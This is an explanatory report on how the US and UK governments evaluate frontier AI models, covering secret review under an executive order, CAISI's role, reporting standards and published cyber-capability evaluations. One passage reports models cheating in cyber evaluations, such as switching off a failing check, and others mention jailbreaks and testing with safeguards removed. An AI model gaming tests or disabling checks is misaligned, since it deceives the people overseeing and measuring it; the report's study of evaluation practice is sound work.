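# Secret and public government evaluation of AI models: standards, legal authority and ways to challenge a restriction

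## What does it mean for a government to evaluate an AI model in secret?

An evaluation of an AI model is a structured test of what the model can do, or how it behaves, that informs a decision. Companies constantly evaluate their own models. Governments have also done so since about 2023, concentrating on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Officials want to find out, ideally before the public can use a model, whether it could help someone break into computer networks or make a chemical or biological weapon.

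A government evaluates an AI model in secret when it withholds some part of the evaluation, such as the tests, the scores or its reasons for what it did next. It rarely withholds everything. Most of the recent cases come from the United States, where a civilian office publishes some of its evaluations in detail. But Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, sets up a classified process for deciding which models are strong enough at hacking to warrant early government access.

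### From a score to a decision

Many evaluations use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a set method for marking the answers. A program often does the marking, and that program is often itself a language model. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) attributes the appeal of automated tests to scale and consistency: evaluators can run thousands of tasks and give every model the same ones. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) cautions in a draft guide that benchmarks cannot meet every objective. Testers therefore also attack models by hand, which practitioners call red-teaming, and run trials that compare people working with and without a model's help.

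Any score depends partly on elicitation, the effort that testers put into drawing out a model's full ability. If a model refuses to write attack code, testers learn little about whether it could, so developers often give government testers a version with weaker safeguards or none. Smaller choices in how a test is set up also affect scores. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the civilian US testing office, tends to get lower scores than other evaluators on a well-known programming benchmark. It suspects the gap comes from differences in the instructions, in the software that connects the model to its tools, and in how much text the model may produce.

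A test score has consequences only once someone sets a threshold, the score at which the government treats a model differently. Regulators and developers both use capability tests to judge whether a system is safe to deploy, according to *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025). On a CAISI benchmark of 285 hard hacking puzzles, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 71% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 solved 46%. The US threshold for hacking ability is classified, but a hypothetical threshold of 60% would apply to GPT-5.5 and not to Opus 4.6. With 285 puzzles, chance alone creates a margin of error of roughly six percentage points either way for a score near the threshold, and a tester who gave Opus more attempts or better tools might raise its score above 60%. A developer that wants to dispute the outcome therefore needs to know both the threshold and how the tester got the score.

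### Five things that can be public or secret

The hacking scores come from a test that CAISI ran in April 2026 on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) anyone can download. The test is a useful case because CAISI made most of the evaluation public and kept a small part secret.

| What can be public or secret | What it contains | In the DeepSeek V4 Pro evaluation |
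|---|---|---|
| Criteria | The abilities under test and any threshold | Public: five subject areas, nine named benchmarks, no threshold |
| Test items | The tasks, the answers and the marking code | Partly secret: CAISI withheld one benchmark, and another uses a non-public task set |
| Results | The scores and the conditions of the test | Public |
| Reasons | The argument that leads from results to a decision | None to give: CAISI restricted nothing |
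| Legal basis | The statute, order or contract behind the government's action | Hardly at issue: CAISI ran downloadable weights on cloud hardware |

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) gives both the scores and the method used to calculate them. CAISI borrowed the method from school examinations, where statisticians estimate each student's ability and each question's difficulty from the same set of answers. The chance that model *i* solves task *j* is σ(θ*ᵢ* − δ*ⱼ*), where θ is the model's ability, δ is the task's difficulty, and σ is a function that turns the difference into a probability between 0 and 1. On the resulting scale, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, give or take 28 points, and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Every 200 points triple the odds of solving a given task, so GPT-5.5's odds were more than ten times DeepSeek V4 Pro's. CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed the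 frontier by about eight months.

The secret part was PortBench, CAISI's own benchmark, in which a model has to rewrite command-line tools in a different programming language. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 74% on a public programming benchmark and 44% on PortBench, while GPT-5.5 scored 81% and 78%. Testers have reason to hide tasks because models learn from public text and may already have seen public questions. Such exposure could explain the wider gap on PortBench, but the two benchmarks also test different skills. NIST has since built a programme around hidden questions. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* says the programme aims to measure performance more objectively than public benchmarks can.

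The hidden tasks also affected the verdict. DeepSeek's own figures put its model level with American models about two months old, while CAISI's larger estimate of the lag relies partly on tests that outsiders cannot rerun. CAISI committed to its list of benchmarks before it saw the results, so it could not have chosen them to fit the results. Outsiders can repeat the public benchmarks and check the statistics, but they have to trust CAISI about PortBench.

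Executive Order 14409 reverses this pattern. The legal text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is public, but the benchmarking process behind the threshold is classified, and officials share assessments with developers "as appropriate". What a developer can contest depends heavily on which of the five is missing. If it has its scores but not the tasks, it can still argue about elicitation. Without the reasons, it has to guess which result counted against it. If the government will not name a legal basis, the developer cannot tell whether the agency had the power to act.

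### Classified, proprietary or just unpublished

People use "secret" for three legal situations that call for different remedies. In the first, the information is classified, which means an authorised official has found that disclosing it could damage national security. Only people with a security clearance and a need to know may see it, and leaking it can be a crime. A developer without cleared staff may be unable to read the government's findings about its own product.

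A trade secret belongs to a company and has commercial value because competitors do not know it. The company can publish it at any time. Government testers handle many trade secrets, including unreleased models and details of how developers trained them. The confidentiality and intellectual-property terms in Executive Order 14409 protect developers against leaks of this material, whether by the government or anyone else.

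The third kind of material is documents that officials have not released, though there may be no law against publishing them. A request under the Freedom of Information Act, the US law on access to federal records, may force their release unless an exemption applies. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported on 10 September that the White House had still not released the voluntary testing framework it had finalised in August. An unreleased document is not necessarily classified. One evaluation file may well hold all three kinds of material: a classified attack technique, a developer's technical data and an ordinary memo about scheduling. An agency that treats the whole file as classified withholds more than the law requires.

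### Who does the testing

CAISI is part of NIST, an agency of the Commerce Department, and is the AI companies' main point of contact in the US government. It began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute and has been called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) since October 2026 at the latest. It chairs the TRAINS taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), in which government experts jointly test for cyber, nuclear, chemical and biological risks. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, the taskforce started with the departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health, and by May 2026 it drew on more than ten agencies.

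The National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service, has the decisive role in classified evaluation because its director decides which models are "covered frontier models" under the executive order. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), another part of the Commerce Department, administers export controls and can require a company to get a licence before it sends controlled technology abroad or shares it with foreign nationals. The UK AI Security Institute tests frontier models and publishes some of its measurements. It has reported, for example, that the length of hacking task a model can finish alone doubles every few months. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act.

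On paper, the two American testers, CAISI and the NSA, divide the work by secrecy. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives CAISI the lead on unclassified evaluations of national security risks and has it coordinate with the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies on others. The two are unevenly matched. *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in August that a senior NSA official wants that access, and that the agency's deputy director did not say which companies were taking part in the government's voluntary programme. CAISI has $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and no permanent head.

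The centre may also be losing its distance from the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move there, and a White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Some critics fear that political staff could soften or suppress findings, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story; others expect the centre to gain influence and perhaps money. The centre still publishes some work. NIST lists an item on GLM-5.3, a Chinese model released on 14 August, and a draft guide open for comment until February 2027. The Associated Press story therefore goes too far in saying that the centre has stopped publishing its research. The current complaint is about the results it leaves out, and the same story says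 that Congress began asking about missing safety reports in August.

### The agreements with five developers

CAISI can download a Chinese open-weight model, but it needs the developer's cooperation to test an American model before release. That cooperation started in August 2024, when Anthropic and OpenAI each signed a memorandum of understanding with the U.S. AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the agreements would give the institute access to major new models before and after public release.

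On 5 May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements too. Anthropic and OpenAI continued to take part under updated memoranda, a spokesperson told Axios (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*). The three new companies signed voluntarily, a day after reports that the administration was considering requiring government clearance for new models.

According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers hand over models before release, frequently with safeguards reduced or removed. Evaluators from across government may take part and give feedback through the TRAINS taskforce, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. By the time of the announcement, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on leading unreleased models. Microsoft's agreement also covers research on methods.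 The company's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* mentions shared datasets and procedures for testing how systems fail or how people might misuse them, and a parallel British agreement on testing safeguards.

NIST's announcement contains no promise to publish results. The Congressional Research Service briefing *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) observed that the 2024 agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and left out some frontier companies. The 2026 round did more to add companies than to make the tests transparent. A company may learn a good deal about its own model from these tests without its customers learning anything.

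### What can follow from a result

The mildest consequence of an evaluation is advice. In 2024 the institute planned to give Anthropic and OpenAI feedback on possible safety improvements, which the companies were free to ignore.

A government can also ask for time with a model before others get it. Executive Order 14409 lets developers give officials access to a covered model for up to 30 days before its release to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. An earlier draft had set the period at up to 90 days, according to a Politico report cited by SiliconANGLE (2026). The choice of partners also determines who gets the model first. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview illustrates the reason for such conditions. The company says the model has found thousands of software vulnerabilities, and it can also work out how to exploit them. Early access gives defenders a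 chance to repair their systems before attackers have the same tool.

Exclusion from government purchasing reduces a company's revenue and harms its reputation but doesn't affect its other customers. The severe form of exclusion is a supply-chain risk designation, which Anthropic has fought in court. Testing can also become part of purchasing less visibly. CAISI has an agreement with the General Services Administration, the government's central buying agency, to support evaluation when agencies buy AI.

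The most restrictive measure is a legal ban on release or continued access. The executive order disclaims any mandatory licensing of AI models but leaves other legal powers intact. In 2026 the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5, a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities, and the shutdown lasted nineteen days. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress consider how that episode affects industry compliance. A developer that has seen a competitor's model shut down may view a request for 30 days differently.

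### Timeline

- **29 August 2024:** The US AI Safety Institute announces testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI.
- **20 November 2024:** The institute announces the TRAINS taskforce.
- **June 2025:** Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turns the institute into CAISI.
- **5 May 2026:** Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI join the testing agreements.
- **2 June 2026:** President Trump signs Executive Order 14409.
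- **9 July 2026:** The Congressional Research Service notes that the administration has required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model.
- **Early August 2026:** The White House finalises its voluntary testing framework, as Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, reports, but does not publish it.
- **12 October 2026:** Reuters relays the plan to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House.

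## How does the classified US review work?

President Trump set up the classified review in section 3 of Executive Order 14409. He gave officials 60 days, until 1 August 2026, to produce a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack and a voluntary framework through which developers could show the government their strongest models early. The steps in the order are public, but how they work in practice is harder to establish because most accounts come from unnamed people who spoke to reporters.

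### The benchmark and the threshold

Under the White House text, the Treasury Secretary, the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the Defense Secretary) and the Secretary of Homeland Security are jointly responsible for building the system. The Secretary of War acts through the director of the NSA, and the Secretary of Homeland Security acts through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian government networks. The same order also has the Treasury lead a clearinghouse where companies and agencies work together to find software vulnerabilities and distribute fixes. The three officials must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the Commerce Secretary, who acts through the director of NIST. The text does not name CAISI, which is part of NIST.

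Their first task is to develop the benchmark, which covers only "advanced cyber capabilities". A model that could help someone make a pathogen but had limited hacking ability would fall outside it. The order doesn't specify any tasks, scoring method or numerical threshold. The Congressional Research Service noted in July that the order also doesn't define a covered frontier model or make clear which organisations should do the technical work on the benchmark and with what resources.

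The officials must then "determine the threshold" at which a model becomes a covered frontier model. The next sentence of the order assigns "such a determination" to the director of the NSA. Read strictly, the phrase refers to the threshold, but it could also mean the decision about a particular model. With a fixed threshold, a developer who knew the number and could rerun the tests could predict the outcome. If the director judges each model separately, the score is only one factor in the decision.

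On either reading, the director must first consult the National Cyber Director, the science adviser and the head of CISA. NIST is not on this second list, so the civilian testers can help design the process but have no guaranteed say in the decision.

### Thirty days before which release?

The developer can then ask the government whether a model under development meets the designation. If it does, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". Many news reports instead count back from public release. PBS described vetting for up to a month before that release, and Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, used the same end point. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that the government and the partners would receive the model together, 30 days before public release.

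The two versions can differ by weeks. Suppose a developer plans to give a model to a group of banks and utilities on 1 October and to everyone else on 1 November. Under the order, officials could begin testing on 1 September. If the 30 days were counted back from the public release, officials would begin on 2 October, a day after the banks and utilities received the model. The order also sets no interval between the partners' release and the public one, so the public may wait much longer than 30 days for a covered model. The 30 days is also a maximum, so a developer and the government could agree on a week.

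The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together. The stated aims are to promote "secure innovation" and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. Elsewhere in the order, Trump told officials to help state and local authorities and critical infrastructure operators obtain better cyber tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. He gave rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as examples. These are plausible partners, but the order doesn't list the trusted partners or provide a procedure for cases where officials object to a company the developer wants to include.

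While the government holds a model, it must follow requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property. The Congressional Research Service warned that federal systems become a more attractive target for attackers if they gather sensitive details about many frontier models. It also expected participating developers to face more probing questions about how they built and trained their models.

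The reviewers may have their own interest in the models. Three days after the order, Trump signed a national security memorandum that directs defence and intelligence agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff. The NSA is assessing models as possible threats while the wider national security establishment is trying to acquire them. This could give the reviewers useful experience, but it also gives them a reason to want early access regardless of the test results.

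Section 3 does not say what officials should do with a worrying result. It gives them no power to extend the 30 days or block a release, and it gives developers no procedure for appealing against a designation. The section ends by stating that it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". That sentence applies only to section 3, so it does not settle whether agencies' powers under other laws amount to licensing in practice. The order's general provisions also state that the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government in court, so a company that thinks the NSA has misjudged its model would have to sue under some other law.

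### The May draft

Trump had been due to sign an earlier version on 21 May. PBS reported that he postponed the ceremony because he feared such a policy could weaken America's technological lead. *White House delay on AI testing order raises regulatory risk*, from the trading website Traders Union, describes the postponed order as a voluntary 90-day vetting scheme. The site is a weak source on its own, but its figure matches the Politico report of a draft with a limit of up to 90 days.

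It is less certain how much else changed. The Next Web called the signed order "downsized", but Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, noted that the order's text was nearly identical to a draft Politico had published on 22 May. Both could be right if the review's length was the main change, or if the 90 days came from an older draft than the one Politico published.

The Congressional Research Service warned that the review might be too short to identify risks and that major developers might decline to join. Trump's shorter limit makes the first problem worse by leaving less time for testing. But it may encourage more developers to join, since one that volunteers loses at most a month to a competitor that does not.

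### Reviews that came before the framework

Officials were already reviewing models while they wrote the framework. In June the government used export controls to take Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market, and it worked with the company on security before the models returned. According to Forlini, the government then worked closely with OpenAI before GPT-5.6's debut on 9 July. Forlini does not say what officials asked for or what OpenAI changed. On 21 July Google said it had given the government access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release.

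Semafor reported in August that people expected the framework to mirror the evaluations already under way, so these cases are a useful guide to it. They also make it less clear how voluntary the process is. No order obliged OpenAI to involve the government in July, but it was preparing its release just after officials had removed a competitor's models from sale, so it had good reason to want their approval.

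### The August framework

On 3 August a White House official told reporters that the framework was complete by the deadline, but the statement did not cover the classified benchmark. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Semafor's sources said that those three companies and Meta had not seen details before a White House briefing on 4 August. The companies may have seen an early draft without the final terms. Even after the briefing, Forlini could not tell whether the text was final.

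According to Forlini's sources, Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies attended. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, also lists Google and reports that the companies present agreed to the arrangement. One of Nolan's sources said that only a handful of companies were present when officials discussed the framework itself. The White House official had said the effort involved "many more" industry partners than the three that saw the draft.

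Most of what outsiders know about the contents comes from Nolan's article and Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Both rely on unnamed people, and Nolan draws partly on the Axios story, so they are not fully independent.

| Question | In the order's text | Reported from unnamed sources | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may read the framework? | No requirement to publish it | Companies that take part | The full list of companies |
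| Which models does it cover? | Models above a threshold for cyber capability | Closed models that are state of the art and pose national security risks | How officials define "state of the art" and "national security risk" |
| What does a developer provide? | Access for up to 30 days before release to partners | A version close to launch, kept in a high-security environment with detailed access logs | Whose access the rules limit |
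| Who reviews the model? | The NSA director makes the determination after consulting others | Officials from several offices | Which offices, and who settles disagreements |
| Who gets early access? | Partners that the developer and the government choose together | No names | The partners, and whether foreign governments qualify |

The framework's reported definition of a covered model differs from the one in Trump's order. The order defines covered models by hacking ability alone, whether they are closed (kept on a company's own servers) or open (with weights anyone can download). The framework reportedly leaves out open models and refers to national security risks in general. A closed model with dangerous biological abilities might therefore qualify under the framework without reaching the NSA's cyber threshold, and an open model could reach the threshold but fall outside the framework.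 Unless officials have reconciled the two definitions in a document that has not leaked, developers have to check their models against both.

According to Axios, the framework explicitly disclaims any restriction on open models after their release. Developers of these models disagree about whether the exclusion helps them. Some people told Nolan that it helps companies trying to catch up, because they face fewer regulatory obstacles. Others worry that customers will prefer closed models that appear to have government approval. Some open-weight companies do not know whether they could submit a model if they wanted to.

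The exclusion also leaves out strong Chinese models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, which Nolan identifies as a main source of concern in Washington. The loss may be small in practice, because Chinese developers have little reason to volunteer for an American security review and CAISI can test their models once the weights are public, as it did with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

Officials reportedly asked companies for models as close as possible to public release. The results then apply to nearly the same model that customers will use, whereas an early version might gain or lose abilities during further training. But a late review leaves the developer little time to fix what the testers find. It also fits poorly with the order, which lets a developer ask about models still under development. Axios reported that companies wanted this early clarity so they could plan.

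Axios wrote that under one rule, "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the review, but it is unclear which employees this means. Nolan took it to mean the developer's own staff, which would restrict a company's internal use of its unreleased model for up to a month. Internal use is a known gap in proposals for AI oversight, because a model can cause harm before anyone outside the company has access to it. Nolan mentions recent hacks by OpenAI's agents that involved an unreleased model. But the phrase could also refer to government employees. The order calls for protection against insider risk while officials have access, and limiting and logging that access are ordinary ways to provide it. Only the text of the rule would show which group it restricts.

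### Why the framework is unpublished

The benchmark is secret because Trump ordered a classified process, but The Next Web described the framework in August as unclassified but not public. The order neither requires nor prevents its publication. A White House official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", claiming discretion more than giving a reason. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) adds that the White House declined to comment on its plan. Forlini could not establish whether officials were worried about national security or did not want outside researchers' opinions.

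The administration has a broader case for keeping the process light. In the order's opening section, Trump rejects "overly burdensome regulation" and promises to deploy the best and most secure technology rapidly. A voluntary arrangement needs less public procedure than a rule that binds everyone, because a company that dislikes the terms can stay out. This argument is weaker for a company that has never seen the terms. Semafor observed that developers that were not at the briefing could face a complicated choice about whether to opt in.

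People who otherwise want quite different things criticized the decision. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called it "baffling" and objected to secret, voluntary rules for such an important technology. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit that wants enforceable federal rules, argued that a rulebook meant to protect the public cannot work if only technology companies know what is in it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute objected to the burden on companies and predicted a "de facto licensing regime" more arbitrary than anything the Biden administration had attempted. Representative Lori Trahan, a co-sponsor of a bill called the FRONTIER Act, wants a civilian agency to do the work, where others can see and question it.

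Publishing the framework would address only some of these objections. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large AI companies, complained that the public cannot judge the quality or relevance of the benchmarks or see who is shaping the framework. Publication might resolve the second complaint but would do little for the first, because the tests would remain classified. Thierer objects to the government's involvement itself, and Trahan to the choice of agency, so neither objection depends entirely on the framework being unpublished.

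The framework was still unpublished on 13 October. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists several unsettled points, including which models the framework covers, who has access to it and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last point affects allies directly. In August, Axios asked the European Union and the United Kingdom whether they might count as trusted partners. The European Union declined to comment and the United Kingdom did not reply. A lawsuit now seeks the framework's text.

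### The instruction to CAISI

CAISI's public reports had given outsiders another way to learn what government testers were finding. According to Value The Markets' *Federal AI Testing Body Limits Public Findings Amid National Security Concerns*, Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told the centre to stop releasing public reports on evaluations of advanced models, citing national security. The article is a second-hand account by a financial website, so its details deserve some caution.

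The main point has better support, because ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), the Associated Press story from November, also reports that the centre suddenly stopped publishing its safety reports. The GLM-5.3 item on NIST's site shows the halt was not complete. Officials may mainly have wanted to withhold findings about American models, but neither article gives the exact terms of the instruction.

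Value The Markets links the instruction to Executive Order 14409, but the order's text does not require it. Trump ordered a new classified process for cyber capabilities and did not mention CAISI's existing reports, some of which cover other subjects. Cairncross may have reasoned that a detailed public report on hacking ability would undermine the secrecy of the new benchmark. That concern would apply much less to reports on subjects such as a model's political censorship or performance in mathematics.

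The centre's work also became harder to follow in May, when the Commerce Department's web page announcing that month's testing agreements disappeared. The address first produced an error message and later led to the centre's own site, according to ARY News' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*, which relays Reuters. The department and the White House did not immediately explain the removal. It could have been routine maintenance, and NIST's announcement of the agreements remains available.

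### Who runs the centre now

CAISI's leadership was unsettled even before the order. In April its director lost the job within days of being hired, and a successor resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has since doubled as acting director. Also around April, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited two White House officials, Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, to help manage the centre, according to the October report from The Information that Reuters relayed. Kratsios directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy.

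Under the plan in that report, the three officials moving to the White House would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. In the November story, two former government officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office, which the story does not name. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. The two reports may describe the same change at different stages.

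If the October report is right, Cairncross has a role at several points. The NSA director must consult him about covered frontier models, he reportedly stopped the centre's public reports, and he would supervise some of its senior staff. The White House has complained about poor coordination, and this arrangement could prevent agencies from duplicating tests or giving developers conflicting instructions. But one political appointee could also influence both the classified decision on a model and what the civilian testers may publish about it.

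The centre's new name, CAISSI, came from an order that Trump signed on 29 September, published by the White House as *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). According to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*, Trump directed the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence". Reuters was using the new name by 12 October, so the centre probably adopted it in the two weeks after the order. Because the order applied to the whole executive branch, the new name is not evidence that the centre has a new mandate.

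### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force and chose Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead it. *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (Associated Press, 2026) lists three other members: Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) adds Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The group reports to Trump and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

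Its job is to coordinate federal work on AI so that the United States keeps its lead and Americans benefit. Trump said that it would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies. The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) noted that Trump had not specified its powers or outlined any oversight. Clayton's position makes a connection with the classified review plausible, because the Director of National Intelligence coordinates the NSA and other intelligence agencies. But section 3 gives Clayton no role, and Trump's announcement, as reported, did not mention the review.

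The task force is also separate from an accord that AI companies signed at the White House a few days earlier. Trump described it as a form of self-policing. By early November the administration had not said how it would monitor whether the companies kept to the accord. In its statement to the Associated Press that month, the White House said Trump had formally established the task force and commissioned a report on AI risks from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology.

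Section 3 of the order has no end date and requires officials to maintain the benchmark, so the review did not expire with the August deadline. According to the most recent detailed reports going into December 2026, CAISI was still in the Commerce Department under an acting director, and some of its staff answered informally to the White House. The administration had not publicly explained how the NSA, CAISI and Clayton's task force would divide the work when a developer submits its next model.

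## How does an open, standardised evaluation work?

In an open evaluation, the testers publish enough about their criteria, methods and results for outsiders to check the conclusion. In a standardised evaluation, different testers follow the same procedures, so readers can compare their scores. In 2026 governments did better at openness than at standardisation. American and British testers published several detailed reports on how well models can hack, but most of the written standards for such reports are still drafts.

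### What an outsider needs to know

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts from governments, civil society, universities and AI companies for *STREAM (ChemBio)*, one of the most detailed checklists for reporting tests of AI models. They designed it for chemical and biological tests but expect much of it to carry over to cybersecurity. It covers only reporting, so a tester could complete every item and still have run a poor test.

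A report should first name the ability under test and the harm it could contribute to. "Hacking" is too broad, because finding a flaw in a program, writing code that exploits it and moving through a company's network are different skills. The report should then give the number of tasks, their format and how the testers mark them. McCaslin and colleagues also want at least one sample task with a model's answer, so that a specialist can judge whether the tasks resemble real work.

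A model's name is not enough to identify it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and a newer version under the same name in May. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that the newer version completed a simulated attack that no model had finished before. In *Best Practice* (2026), ten members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, also warn that two providers may serve the same model with materially different abilities.

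The report must also state whether the model's safeguards were on. McCaslin and colleagues criticise developers who publish only results with safeguards on, because those results can make a model look less dangerous than it would be after a successful jailbreak (a trick that defeats the safeguards).

Elicitation is harder to describe because it involves many small choices. Testers often adjust their prompts and settings until a model performs well. If they make these adjustments on the same tasks they use for the reported score, the score will overstate the model's ability. The International Network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes. As a starting point, it suggests using 70–80% of the tasks for adjustments and keeping 20–30% unseen for the final test. A tester who wanted 40 unseen tasks would need about 133 to 200 in total.

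Elicitation also includes setting a computing budget, usually a cap on tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *More compute, more capability* shows that raising the cap changes the measured ability, the difficulty of the tasks a model can solve and the apparent speed of progress. This mattered less until recently, because many models got stuck early and extra tokens did not help. AISI now thinks that tests with standard budgets may underestimate the upper limit of models' hacking ability.

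Readers also need the number of attempts and the scoring rule. The main figure in the institute's pre-release tests is pass@*k*, which AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* defines as the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in *k* separate attempts. Other testers average over all attempts, which gives a lower number unless the model gets the same result on every attempt at each task. If a language model marks the answers, the testers should compare its marks with human marks on a sample of answers.

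A model may also get a correct answer by cheating, for example by looking it up online or switching off a check that its code has failed. In July the UK AI Security Institute reported cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. A percentage score doesn't show whether a model cheated, so outsiders can find such cases only in the transcripts, the step-by-step records of what the model did.

A model's score is easier to interpret alongside human results on the same questions. The UK AI Security Institute reports that people with doctorates or equivalent experience scored 48% on its chemistry questions and 38% on its biology questions, so a model that answered half the biology questions correctly would have outscored them. If a human comparison is not feasible, McCaslin and colleagues want testers to explain why and offer another reference point.

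The last two items are the uncertainty in the result and the threshold for judging it. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 74% to 89%, so another model that answers 87 correctly is not clearly better. McCaslin and colleagues ask testers to state which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous ability, and whether they decided this before the test.

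Developers' own thresholds rarely meet that standard. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded the safety policies of twelve companies against 65 criteria. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, often because its thresholds used words such as "severe" without a measurable condition. The grades cover only companies' written commitments, and their internal practice may be more exact. But even with perfect test results, an outsider could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold described only as "severe".

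### Three published evaluations

Three reports from 2026 show how far government testers go in practice. NIST reported on DeepSeek V4 Pro, which CAISI tested in April. AISI published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. UK AISI and CAISI jointly published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, which covers a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

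| What the report gives | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Mythos Preview | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers | CAISI | AISI | Both |
| Publication | 1 May 2026 | April 2026 | 23 July 2026 |
| Safeguards | Not stated | Not stated | Off for American closed models; Kimi K3's own did not prevent attacks |
| Attempts | Not stated | 5 per challenge, 10 on a simulated network | 10 on the same simulated network |
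| Token budget | 500,000 to 1 million, weighted | 2.5 million to 100 million | 100 million on the network |
| Human comparison | None | Estimated 20 hours for the network attack | The same estimate |
| Uncertainty | 95% interval for the overall score | Lowest and highest results on the network | 95% intervals |
| Threshold | None | None | None |

CAISI documented its DeepSeek set-up well. It ran the model with the developer's recommended settings and reproduced DeepSeek's own score on a public science test, which made a configuration error unlikely. For tasks that required the model to act on a computer, it used a ready-made agent from Inspect, a free testing package. Another laboratory with the same hardware could repeat much of this.

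The hacking result is less reliable. DeepSeek V4 Pro's score of 32% on the 285 puzzles is partly an estimate, because CAISI ran only some of them and used its statistical model to infer the overall score. The report does not state how many puzzles CAISI ran or whether the American models had their safeguards on. If they did, refusals may have lowered those models' scores and made the published gap in ability smaller than the true one. CAISI said it would publish a description of PortBench, the benchmark whose tasks it withheld.

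The British test of Mythos Preview used two kinds of task. The first was capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to break into a system and retrieve hidden text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time at the expert level, where no model had completed a task before April 2025. The second was "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16.

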